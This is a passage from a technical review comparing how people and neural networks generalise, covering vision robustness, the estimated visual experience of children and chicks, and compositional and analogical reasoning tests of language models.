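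They tested 37 models that, like CLIP, measure the similarity between a picture and a phrase. A model had to give the correct pair a higher similarity than it gave to about 95% of unrelated pictures, each paired with the phrase that suited it best. No model passed this threshold on more than 79.8% of the full set or 59.6% of the harder one. Newer models were only slightly better on the harder set, where those released in 2022 averaged 48.4%, those from 2024 51.4% and those from 2025 52.4%.

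These figures probably overstate the difficulty. A model could rank the right phrase above all the others and still miss the threshold. The harder set may also contain more wrong pictures than the full one, because web searches sometimes return the wrong image, which would match its phrase poorly. The test does show that web-scale training leaves large differences between concepts, which a test with 16 everyday categories cannot detect.

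### Errors on a scale of human difficulty

Li and colleagues report that error consistency between people and models on LAION-C ranges from 0 to 0.4, although a figure caption gives the range as 0.15 to 0.45. The values are similar to those for older models in 2021, so the team concludes that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to test with error consistency. Each picture has only one human response, so it isn't known how well two people would have agreed. Differences in accuracy also limit how high error consistency can be. On the checkerboard, the most accurate model was right on 98.6% of the pictures and the average person on 53.1%. Even if the model had missed only pictures that people also missed, its error consistency with them could not have exceeded about 0.03. Over all six distortions, the limit for EVA-G is about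 0.6, so the gap in accuracy cannot fully explain values below 0.4.

Xu and colleagues deal with some of these problems by comparing models and people at matched levels of difficulty. They reanalysed 14 of the 17 test sets from the 2021 comparison, where several people had seen the same pictures. For every distortion and strength, they calculated how far it lowered human accuracy, using a measure called Glass's delta:

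$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_u}{s_u}.$$

Here *l* is an observer's accuracy on the logit scale, and bars mark averages over observers for the distorted (*d*) and undistorted (*u*) pictures. The standard deviation *s_u* comes from the undistorted pictures alone, so the unit is the same for every distortion. The undistorted scores averaged 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people scored 75% on blurred pictures (1.10 on the logit scale), delta would be (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28 ≈ −3.7. At 50% accuracy it would be about −7.6.

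The group then fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the conditions. Four curves gave the best fit, and they took these as four regimes:

- In the reference regime, people do about as well as on undistorted pictures.
- In the near-OOD regime, their accuracy falls moderately.
- In the far-OOD regime, it falls much further, but people can still recognise some objects.
- In the extreme-OOD regime, they can only guess, so their errors reveal nothing about how they see.

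The boundary of the far-OOD regime is uncertain because few conditions fall there. Still, the difficulty of a distortion predicted people's errors better than its type did. People's confusions were more similar between moderately blurred and moderately noisy pictures than between moderately and strongly blurred ones.

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people in the near-OOD and far-OOD regimes. Besides error consistency, they measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers who both misclassify a picture give the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the agreement among people, so a value of 1 would mean a model agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

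In the near-OOD regime, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. In the far-OOD regime, vision-language models and transformers made more human-like errors than convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under strong blur and uniform noise. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of transformers and convolutional networks, but its results support the order given here.) In both regimes, people's errors were much more consistent with each other's than with any model's.

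This ranking does not isolate the effect of architecture. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from standard ImageNet, while the CLIP models learned from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images. Their lead might come from the captions, the wider range of pictures or both. The results for CLIP models with a convolutional image network do suggest that architecture has an effect. Like other convolutional networks, these models were more human-like in the near-OOD regime than in the far-OOD regime, despite very different training data.

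Matching pictures on their difficulty for people also does not equalise the models' accuracy. Transformers were often more accurate than the other image networks on easy pictures, and convolutional networks did very badly on some of the hardest ones. Differences in accuracy between a model and people lower the highest possible error consistency, so the reversal between the two regimes could partly reflect which family was closest to people in accuracy, rather than which used the most similar features.

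### Shape bias and the limits of human-likeness

If models err differently because they rely on different cues, training them to use human cues might make them both more human-like and more robust. Shape is the obvious cue to try, since adults choose by shape rather than texture about 96% of the time. Many standard networks do so 20% to 40% of the time. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) calls this range usual for networks whatever their design or training data, but that is too broad, because a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures had already reached 81%. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) notes that shape bias in vision-language models also varies with the language input.

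Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 1.5 million photographs, which were blurred, pale and low-contrast at first and gradually became clearer, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. One version raised shape bias from 34% to 70% and ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. Another reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version with the strongest changes reached a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range.

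In an experiment on a smaller dataset, gradual changes in contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for gradual changes in sharpness alone. When the group shuffled the stages, so that the network saw the same kinds of alteration in random order, its shape bias was lower. The photographs, architecture and objective were the same for both orders, so the training schedule can influence which cues a network prefers.

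A model can prefer shape to texture on cue-conflict pictures and still be poor at recognising shapes. Lu and colleagues also tested models on scenes in which ordinary things, such as buildings or trees, are arranged to form a hidden shape. GPT-4o identified the shape in 15.2% of these pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%, even though they were told to look for one. The ResNet-50 with the strongest developmental training identified 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures identified only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. It had apparently learned to prefer an object's outline to its texture without learning to assemble a shape from scattered parts.

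*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the models recognised shapes much better if the shapes belonged to familiar objects, while people were almost perfect with both familiar and abstract shapes. This suggests that the models depend on known categories, whereas people can rely on the shape itself. A test such as LAION-C cannot reveal this difference because all its objects come from familiar categories.

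Researchers can also train models directly to match human judgements, such as which objects are similar. Xu and colleagues cite Muttenthaler and colleagues' *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) as evidence that closer alignment with people improves robustness. If so, making models more human-like and making them more robust are compatible aims up to a point. While a model is less accurate than people, it can improve by learning to recognise pictures that they recognise, which makes its errors more like theirs. Once it is as accurate as people, it can improve further only by getting right some of the pictures that they get wrong, which makes its pattern of successes and failures less like theirs.

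## How much experience people and animals need

Many of the most robust networks learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, but robustness may not require that many. People are also robust, and it is unclear whether they have as much visual experience as these networks. If human robustness comes from a lifetime of visual experience, young children should be much less robust than adults. If young children are already robust, a large dataset is probably only one way to achieve robustness. Researchers have tested this by studying children, by training networks on video from children's head cameras, and by simulating what newborn chicks see.

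### Children from the age of four

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) adapted the laboratory protocol for children. They tested 146 children and adolescents from schools in Bern, in four groups (ages 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 and 13–15), and nine adults, for a total of 23,474 trials. Each person took part in one of three experiments:

- In the noise experiment, 0%, 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels turned black or white.
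- In the eidolon experiment, the pictures had distortions with a reach of 0, 4, 8 or 16.
- In the cue-conflict experiment, shape and texture pointed to different categories.

The pictures appeared for 300 milliseconds instead of 200, and the children answered by pointing at one of 16 icons on a sheet of paper. Each child played a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide in training, and heard a short story that explained the distortions. In the noise experiment, for example, the story was that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures. The group used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, to avoid discouraging the children. This slightly favours people, because nobody selected the photographs for being easy for networks.

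The youngest children were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures, but as the distortion grew, they lost accuracy at almost the same relative rate as adults. On the two stronger levels of noise and eidolon distortion, VGG-19 and a ResNeXt-101, both trained on standard ImageNet, were 15% to 30% less robust than the 4- to 6-year-olds.

Much of the children's disadvantage came from a few categories. They recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did almost as well as adults on airplanes. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann concluded that young children have learned fewer categories but already recognise the familiar ones robustly.

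The claim that the youngest children were about as robust as adults depends on dividing each age group's accuracy on distorted pictures by its accuracy on undistorted ones. The researchers pointed out that this overstates the robustness of weak observers, since someone who guessed every time would lose no accuracy and appear perfectly robust. Absolute accuracy rose with age, most of all between the first two age groups. More experience may have helped, but so may better attention or a better understanding of the task.

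The children also seemed to use much the same cues as adults. Shape bias was 88% at ages 4 to 6 and 97% in adults. It was 8% for VGG-19 and 57% for BiT-M, the most shape-biased of the five networks. On noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

Each experiment had only three adults, and the children could stop after any block of 20 pictures, so the youngest completed far fewer than the adults. A four-year-old also has four years of visual experience, which could itself be a large dataset.

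### Counting the images in a childhood

To find out how large, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann estimated how many images a person has seen by a given age. They based the estimate on fixations, the short pauses between eye movements in which people take in most visual information. For the youngest group, whose average age was just over five, the calculation has four steps:

1. Sleep studies suggest that a child of this age has been awake for about 99.4 million seconds.
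2. Children of this age fixate for about 390 milliseconds at a time when they inspect a picture, which gives 2.56 fixations per second.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 254 million fixations.
4. Successive fixations often show nearly the same scene, so the total has to be divided by some number to count only new images.

The last step is to convert fixations into images. There is no measurement to base this on, so the group used four different assumptions. One counts every fixation as an image, and the others divide the total number of fixations by 3, 24 or 60. The table shows the results in millions of images.

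| Age group | Every fixation | Divided by 3 (about one image a second) | Divided by 24 (about one every eight seconds) | Divided by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 254 | 85 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| 7–9 | 405 | 135 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 10–12 | 571 | 190 | 23.8 | 9.5 |
| 13–15 | 779 | 259 | 32.4 | 13.0 |
| Adults (average age 28) | 2,024 | 675 | 84.3 | 33.7 |

The paper describes the last column as one new image a minute, but dividing the number of fixations by 60 works out to one image every 23 seconds for a five-year-old. One image a minute would give 1.7 million images, not many more than ImageNet's 1.3 million.

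A network's experience can also be counted in two ways, as dataset size (the number of different images) or sample size (all images shown, including repeats). Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann thought sample size was best compared with the two higher human estimates, and dataset size with the two lower ones. This is reasonable, because a second glance at the same kitchen is more like a repeated image than a new one.

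They compared the children with three robust networks. BiT-M had a dataset size of 14 million and a sample size of 420 million, SWSL had 940 million and 978 million, and SWAG, which was pre-trained on Instagram pictures, had 3.6 billion and 7.2 billion. BiT-M and SWSL were about as robust as a 6- to 7-year-old, and SWAG was within two percentage points of the 13- to 15-year-olds. Dividing each network's total by the estimate for children of similar robustness gives how many times as much data it used. For BiT-M and SWSL, the human figures here are interpolated for a child of six and a half.

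| Network | Sample size, every fixation counted | Sample size, one image a second | Dataset size, one image every eight seconds | Dataset size, lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | 1.3 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| SWSL | 3 | 9 | 70 | 170 |
| SWAG | 9 | 28 | 110 | 280 |

SWAG used many times more data than the children under every assumption. For BiT-M, the difference ranges from none to a factor of four, well within the uncertainty of the estimate. According to the journal text, BiT-M's dataset matches a child's if every waking second counts as an image, but the figures match at one image every eight seconds. The child would have had over 20 times as much data as BiT-M if every fixation were compared with the network's 14 million distinct images.

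The comparison with the two ImageNet networks has a similar problem. The children were more robust, although the networks' sample sizes of 95 million and 115 million images were close to a five-year-old's 85 million at one image a second. But the networks' dataset contained only 1.3 million different images, and by the two lower estimates the children had seen three to eight times as many. The children's advantage could therefore partly reflect a larger dataset.

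These networks also don't establish the minimum amount of data a network needs. BiT-M was about as robust as SWSL, whose dataset was 67 times as large, and the experiments on noise training and data composition produced large gains with a few million images or fewer. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann considered only networks related to ResNet, choosing the most robust at each dataset size. Their results are good evidence that people don't need billions of images, but not that people learn more from each image than the best possible network would.

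### Learning the same new categories

Counting the images that people and networks learn from is much easier when both learn the same new categories. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) used artificial three-dimensional objects that were new to both. A program that imitates embryonic growth and evolution started from a simple solid, produced three "parents" and then varied each one. Objects with the same parent formed a category, so its members had a family resemblance but no single defining feature.

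People and networks learned from the same 36 pictures, which showed six objects per category from two angles. They went through these pictures six times. After each choice, people learned whether it was right and, if not, saw the correct category. Each round ended with a test, without feedback, on 51 new pictures of familiar objects from new angles and new objects from the same three categories. Guessing would score 33%.

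The six networks had already been trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for what adults know about objects. The table gives accuracies in percent. The human figures come from the last round, and the networks' figures from their best rounds.

| Learners | Training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 (average) | 92.3 | 74.6 |
| Vision transformer, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet (average) | 96.3 | 83.1 |

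The group measured data efficiency as the gain in accuracy on new pictures per training picture, and found that it was similar for people and networks. So networks that already have general visual knowledge can learn new categories from about as few examples as people can.

They did find a difference in how learning progressed, which they called generalisation lag:

$$\Delta G=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{train},i}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{test},i}\bigr).$$

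Here *E* contains the rounds in which the learner was above chance on the training pictures and its test accuracy had not yet begun to fall. The lag was 0.002 for people, 0.048 for ConvNeXt, 0.178 for the vision transformer and about 0.25 for EfficientNet. What people learned about the training pictures carried over to new ones at once. The networks first learned details of particular pictures, and their accuracy on new pictures trailed their accuracy on the training pictures.

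This lag is measured against each learner's own progress on the training pictures, so a network that memorises 36 pictures quickly will have a large lag even if it generalises as well as a person. Both people and networks were clearly above chance on new pictures by the second round, so the lag doesn't mean that people were ahead on these. The result suggests that networks learn differently from people, not that they learn less efficiently.

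The human sample was very small, with 12 participants. Huber and colleagues excluded one who started above chance and four who showed no clear improvement, which probably raised the human average. The networks were also pre-trained, so the experiment compared how people and networks learn new categories once they can already see. It does not answer the larger question in the study of children, which was how much experience it takes to see robustly in the first place.

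### Networks trained on a child's view

Researchers can train a network on the images a child sees instead of counting them. SAYCam contains nearly 500 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for an hour or two a week, between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained networks on it in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020).

In a later study, *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained vision transformers on each child's recordings separately, without labels. They then kept each network fixed, added a simple readout for each of nine recognition and segmentation tasks, and expressed the scores as a percentage of those of the same architecture trained on all of ImageNet.

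A network trained on 194 hours of video from one child's view scored 70%, as did one trained on a tenth of ImageNet. An untrained network scored 19%. A network trained on 200 hours of short, varied YouTube clips scored 75%, so the child's view was somewhat less useful than more diverse video. The networks trained on the child's video also depended more on backgrounds, perhaps because the video showed objects in only a few places.

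These results allow a rough check on the lifetime estimates. At five frames a second, 194 hours of video contain about 3.5 million frames, which were about as useful for training as 128,000 ImageNet photographs. That is one photograph for every five or six seconds of video, which is between the one-second and eight-second assumptions. This rate depends on the training method and the tasks, and it probably falls as more video is added. Pooling all three children's video, 472 hours, barely raised the score above that of the first child alone.

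### From millions of years to fourteen

Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, had already estimated how much such video a network would need to match people. He combined SAYCam with other head-camera recordings and several hundred films, for 1,301 hours of video. He trained networks on all of it and on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of it, then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of hours.

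He used two self-supervised methods. One trained a network to identify which five-minute episode a frame came from. The other, DINO, trained a network to give similar descriptions of differently altered copies of a frame. He then trained the networks further on the practice pictures that the human participants had seen, and measured their OOD accuracy on the 17 test sets from the 2021 comparison. At the rate of improvement he measured, the first method would need about 33 million years of video to match people (95% confidence interval 1.4 million to 2.5 billion), and DINO would need over a trillion years.

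Small changes in the slope of the line change these estimates greatly. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, for example, the first method had the right label among its five best guesses 42.6% of the time, and Orhan set the human level at 90%. His estimate of 0.9 million years implies a gain of about seven percentage points for every tenfold increase in video. If the gain were eight points, the estimate would fall to about 125,000 years. The estimates also depend on the trend continuing far beyond the data and the network staying the same size.

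Two years later, Orhan dropped the second assumption. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, trained 78 vision transformers on up to 4,971 hours of video, most of it from adults' head cameras. Besides the amount of video *n*, he varied the number of parameters *d* and the number of pixels per picture *r*, and fitted the formula

$$\text{accuracy}=f_1(n)\,f_2(d)\,f_3(r),\qquad f_i(x)=a_i+b_i\log x.$$

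Each factor is a linear function of the logarithm of its variable, with its own constants *a* and *b*. Because the three factors multiply, more video brings a larger gain when the network and pictures are larger. The table gives measured accuracy on the 17 test sets for the largest network tested and projected accuracy for two larger ones. In the strict setting, the only labelled examples were the practice pictures. The lenient setting added 2% of ImageNet's labelled photographs, to allow for people's earlier experience with named objects. People averaged 72.3% on these tests.

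| | Video (years) | Parameters (billions) | Picture width (pixels) | Strict (%) | Lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.6 | 0.6 | 476 | 28.0 | 39.0 |
| Projected, 5 times larger | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1,064 | 34.7 | 52.7 |
| Projected, 25 times larger | 14.2 | 15.8 | 2,380 | 45.0 | 70.6 |

The estimate fell from tens of millions of years to about 14 years, mainly because it allowed for a larger network and larger images. When Orhan kept both small, he again got estimates of one million to 100 million years for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. A network that seems to have too little human-like data may therefore be limited by its number of parameters or the number of pixels in its images.

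Fourteen years of continuous video is less than the roughly 19 years a 28-year-old has spent awake, but more than four times a five-year-old's waking experience. The projection also extends each factor 25 times beyond the largest network trained, and the strict version still falls 27 points short of people. The projection shows that generic methods could conceivably reach human-level robustness from human-like video, but no network in the study came close to that level.

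*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses a newer dataset, BabyView, to train models that connect pictures with language. BabyView contains 863 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, which is still only about 3% of the time that one five-year-old has been awake.

The order of experience may matter as well as its amount. When Lu and colleagues trained networks without a web-scale dataset, in an order based on human visual development, the networks became more resistant to image corruptions and relied more on shape.

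### Newborn chicks

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with a child. Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers with two screens and no real objects. For the first week, each chick saw a single virtual object that turned through only 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks stay close to the first object they get to know, so Wood could tell whether they recognised it by how long they spent near each screen. They recognised it from all 11 new ranges of viewpoints, even though a change of angle could alter the picture more than a change of object.

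Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine. A virtual chick moved around in them and recorded 80,000 small pictures for each of the four rearing conditions. The group trained vision transformers on these pictures without labels, using the loss

$$\ell_t=-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_{t+1})/\tau}+e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_k)/\tau}},$$

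where *z_t* is the network's internal description of frame *t*, sim measures the similarity of two descriptions and τ is a constant. The loss falls when a frame's description resembles those of the next two frames more than those of other frames in the batch. As the chick moves, neighbouring frames show the same object from slightly different angles, so the network learns to treat these views as alike.

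All of these transformers performed as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest did worse than the others. A convolutional network trained in a similar way did 7.3% better than the transformers, possibly because it has more spatial structure built in. All the transformers improved as the number of pictures rose from 1,250 to 80,000, but the larger ones did not need more pictures than the smaller ones.

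Pandey and colleagues matched the surroundings but not the number of images. They estimate that a visual system learning ten times a second, and awake half the time, would process about 430,000 images on its first day. By that estimate, the transformers were trained on less than a fifth of a day's images, though they went through those images 100 times.

However, the networks had other help in the test. The group read out their answers with a simple classifier trained on labelled pictures of both objects. In the main test, these pictures covered 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoints. The chicks had no labels and had not seen the second object before the test week. The transformers still matched the chicks when the classifier learned from a single range of viewpoints, and they scored above chance with a readout that used no labels.

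The experiment is strong evidence that a generic network can generalise to new viewpoints from data with very little variety, if it learns from continuous movement. But recognising one of two objects from a new angle is much easier than recognising 16 categories under heavy noise, and the chicks were not tested on anything like the harder task.

### Possible explanations

If people do need less data than networks for the same robustness, one reason may be that evolution gave the brain a structure suited to objects and space, or even an implicit knowledge of physics. The chick experiment shows that recognition from new viewpoints doesn't require much built-in structure, and the networks trained on SAYCam learned broad categories without it. Inborn structure could still matter more for resisting noise or blur, though adding a simulated visual cortex to a network helped only a little with such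 distortions on full ImageNet.

The continuity of visual experience is the best-tested explanation. The transformers learned from successive frames, and Pandey and colleagues cite experiments in which newborn chicks also relied on how things change over time. But continuity alone doesn't make video a better source than photographs. In Orhan's 2021 study, the method that used the order of frames did no better on the full dataset than DINO, which treated every frame as a separate picture. In the SAYCam experiments, millions of continuous frames were only as useful as a much smaller number of varied photographs.

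Children and chicks also choose what to look at. A child can pick up a cup and turn it round to get the views that were missing, whereas networks trained on head-camera video get views that someone else chose. The virtual chick's movements supplied varied views, but the network did not control those movements. Pandey and colleagues name this passive training as a limitation and propose agents that collect their own pictures.

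The evidence on touch is more limited. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann cite work by Jacobs and Xu (2019) in which object representations depended less on viewpoint in networks trained on both vision and touch than in networks trained on vision alone. This work again concerns viewpoint, not the distortions on which children outperformed ImageNet networks.

Sleep might increase the amount of data without new experience, if the brain replays memories and recombines them into new examples. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann also describe a model by Deperrois and colleagues (2022) that alternates between learning from pictures, reconstructing altered versions of stored ones and generating new ones from mixtures of memories. The last two phases imitate different stages of sleep, and adding them made the model's internal representations more robust. If children learn this way, they learn from more examples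 than a count of their fixations suggests, and are less data-efficient than they appear.

These experiments mostly show that a factor can help a network. To show that it explains human robustness, researchers would also have to vary it in people, but they can rarely do this with young children's sleep, touch or movement. They can do it in animals through controlled rearing, and testing whether newly hatched chicks recognise noisy or blurred objects would fill an obvious gap.

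### Evolution as training

All these comparisons include only experience after birth, but brains are not randomly connected at birth. Over millions of years, animals that could recognise food and predators in fog or twilight left more descendants, and this selection shaped the brains of later generations. If evolution counts as training, the total experience behind a five-year-old's vision is enormous, and Orhan's figure of 33 million years seems less absurd. Orhan himself suggested that a reader who believes in inborn structure might see "the footprints of evolution" in such estimates.

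Unlike ordinary training, though, evolution passes on genes that influence how a new brain grows and learns, not pictures or the finished connections of an experienced brain. That makes it more like the search for a good architecture and training method than like extra passes over a dataset. Networks benefit from a similar search, because engineers have spent years trying designs and keeping those that worked on ImageNet, and people don't count the discarded experiments as part of a network's sample size.

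The right starting point therefore depends on the question. A child's lifetime is a useful comparison for someone who wants to train a robust network with less data, because it suggests how little new experience a learner with a suitable starting structure may need. It doesn't show whether robustness can arise from little data in total, because the starting structure may itself be the product of an immense amount of experience. The 2024 experiment with new objects avoided part of this problem by giving the networks prior experience too, through pretraining on ImageNet, and the difference in data efficiency disappeared.

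## Language and abstract reasoning

The vision tests distorted images without changing the objects in them, for example by adding heavy noise to a picture of a dog. Tests of language or reasoning can instead keep every word and symbol clear but change the rules or how they are combined. If the pattern found in vision is general, a network's training data should matter more than its architecture here too.

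The best-controlled experiments test compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of known parts. Someone who learns that "to blorp" means to hop on one leg can immediately follow the instruction "blorp twice, then sit down". Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks lack this ability.

### An invented language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested people and a network on the same invented language, in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. The simplest words each stand for one circle: "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Three other words act on their neighbours, and a learner has to work out how from examples like these:

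- "dax fep" gives red, red, red, so "fep" repeats the word before it three times.
- "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, so "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first.
- "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red, so "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it.

A person who has understood this can interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug" without having seen it before. The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and the part after it gives blue. Swapping the two gives blue, green, red, green.

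Participants studied 14 instructions, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new ones. The 25 people in the analysis gave exactly the right row of circles 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. About a quarter of their errors came from translating every word into one circle, as if "fep" were a colour too. Lake and Baroni left out people who failed attention checks. They also left out a person's answers from any stage whose examples that person had not managed to reproduce, so the human scores describe people who had learned the examples.

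Lake and Baroni trained the network, a small standard transformer with 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one episode "dax" might mean red, and in the next it might repeat the word before it. The network could therefore succeed only by working out the meanings from the examples in the current episode and combining them. The training episodes excluded the grammar used in the human experiment, and the network's parameters stayed fixed during the test.

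The network gave the right answer 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time for the longer answers. These figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. When the same network always gave its most probable answer, it made no errors. Its score was close to the human score partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them.

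The comparison with other training methods is better evidence about causes. One control network also trained on many grammars, but every question repeated one of the study examples, so the network could succeed by copying. It predicted people's answers only slightly better than random guessing. Training on many grammars was therefore not enough to match people's answers without practice in combining words.

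Lake and Baroni also used two existing tests, SCAN and COGS, in which a network translates sentences into actions or logical formulas. They trained transformers on episodes created by shuffling the meanings of the words, and compared them with the same kind of transformer trained in the ordinary way. The table gives error rates in percent.

| What is new in the test | Ordinary training | Training on episodes |
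|---|---|---|
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only by itself (SCAN) | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| Combinations with "around right" (SCAN) | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| Combinations with "opposite right" (SCAN) | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| Known sentence types with new words or roles (COGS) | 6.08 | 0.87 |

Both networks used standard transformer components, although the one trained on episodes processed its study examples in a more modular way. This is strong evidence that training can produce an ability that many researchers thought required a special architecture. It doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, because Lake and Baroni did not try the same training on a different architecture.

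However, the network trained on episodes was wrong every time on SCAN's test with longer action sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the question inside it is new. In the terms used for vision, the training covers the kind of task, and the network extrapolates only within that kind.

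Adults have had a lot of practice learning and combining words, so their success is not evidence of an inborn ability either. Lake and Baroni point out that children get better at learning words as they grow up, but don't claim that children learn from anything like 100,000 artificial grammars.

### Puzzles with a shuffled alphabet

Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections, and their training is not controlled in this way. Researchers usually cannot inspect the training data, but they can alter a familiar puzzle so that having seen the original no longer helps much.

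In one such puzzle, the solver sees a change to a row of letters and has to make the same change to another row. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, matched or beat people on many puzzles like this.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with altered alphabets, which they showed to people and models along with each puzzle. If e and m trade places, for example, the letter after d is m, so a b c d becomes a b c m, and i j k l should become i j k e. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell reordered between two and twenty letters in some alphabets and used symbols instead of letters in others.

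On the simplest puzzles, the 259 people whose answers counted were about equally accurate with every alphabet. The three GPT models became much less accurate as the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell also altered puzzles in which a grid of digits follows a rule and one cell is blank. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest type, all alphabets | 75.4 | 45.2 |
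| Letter strings, three added complications | 26.0 | 19.5 |
| Digit grid, blank at the bottom right | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Digit grid, blank in a random cell | 77.1 | 47.7 |
| Digit grid with symbols for digits | 70.4 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original digit grids, but its score fell by 33 points when the blank moved, although the rule was the same. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference. GPT-4's failures therefore depended on the type of alteration, and a test of "novelty" that used only one type could have suggested either that the model generalises or that it doesn't. People had low accuracy on the complicated letter strings with any alphabet, so those puzzles reveal little about how people and models differ.

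Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to an earlier version of this work. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because solvers must find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run short programs, which it mostly used to look up positions. It did about as well as people with these programs, but significantly worse without them. By their count of its errors, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two when it could use programs. Results were nearly identical with a new alphabet, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the puzzles.

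The reply shows that GPT-4 could solve many of these puzzles with code, but it doesn't isolate the effect of counting. With code, GPT-4 also reasoned step by step in writing, which may have helped by itself, whereas without code it was told to give only the answer. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabet, which is most of what the simplest puzzles require. Difficulty with counting also doesn't obviously explain the results with the moved blank, since GPT-4 found the blank's position in nine out of nine trials.

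Running code changed GPT-4's accuracy without changing its training data or architecture, so its accuracy depends on more than those two factors. Lewis and Mitchell left models trained specifically for reasoning to later work, so their results should not be applied to the models of 2025 and 2026. The ARC-AGI puzzles provide evidence about those newer models.

### Training text and architecture

Researchers can separate the effects of data and architecture in language models they train themselves. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs on the Line* with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. They varied the training text, the architecture, the size of the network, the optimiser settings, the amount of text the network can process at once, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces called tokens.

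Instead of accuracy, they measured the same cross-entropy loss as in image classification, averaged over tokens. At a loss of 3, the network typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%, and at a loss of 2 about 14%. For each checkpoint they plotted the loss on ordinary text against the loss on test questions. The points for one kind of network and one training text follow a curve of the form

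$$L_y = K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y .$$

Here *L_x* is the loss on ordinary text and *L_y* is the loss on the test. *E_x* and *E_y* are the lowest losses that such networks can reach, and *K* and *κ* set the shape of the curve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *E_x* = 2.5, *E_y* = 3, *K* = 1 and *κ* = 0.5. A checkpoint with a loss of 3.5 on ordinary text then has a test loss of 3 + √1 = 4. If more training lowered its loss on ordinary text to 2.75, its test loss would fall to 3 + √0.25 = 3.5, a move along the same curve. A different training text that gave *K* = 2 would put the network on a higher curve, with test losses of 5 and 4 at the same two losses on ordinary text. Similarly, in the surveys of image models, most changes moved a network along the line and few moved it off.

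Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or tokenizer shifted it only slightly, and network size and optimiser settings had almost no effect. Further training on the same kind of text moved a network along its curve without shifting the curve. This agrees with the image experiments in which the composition of the training data mattered more to effective robustness than the number of images.

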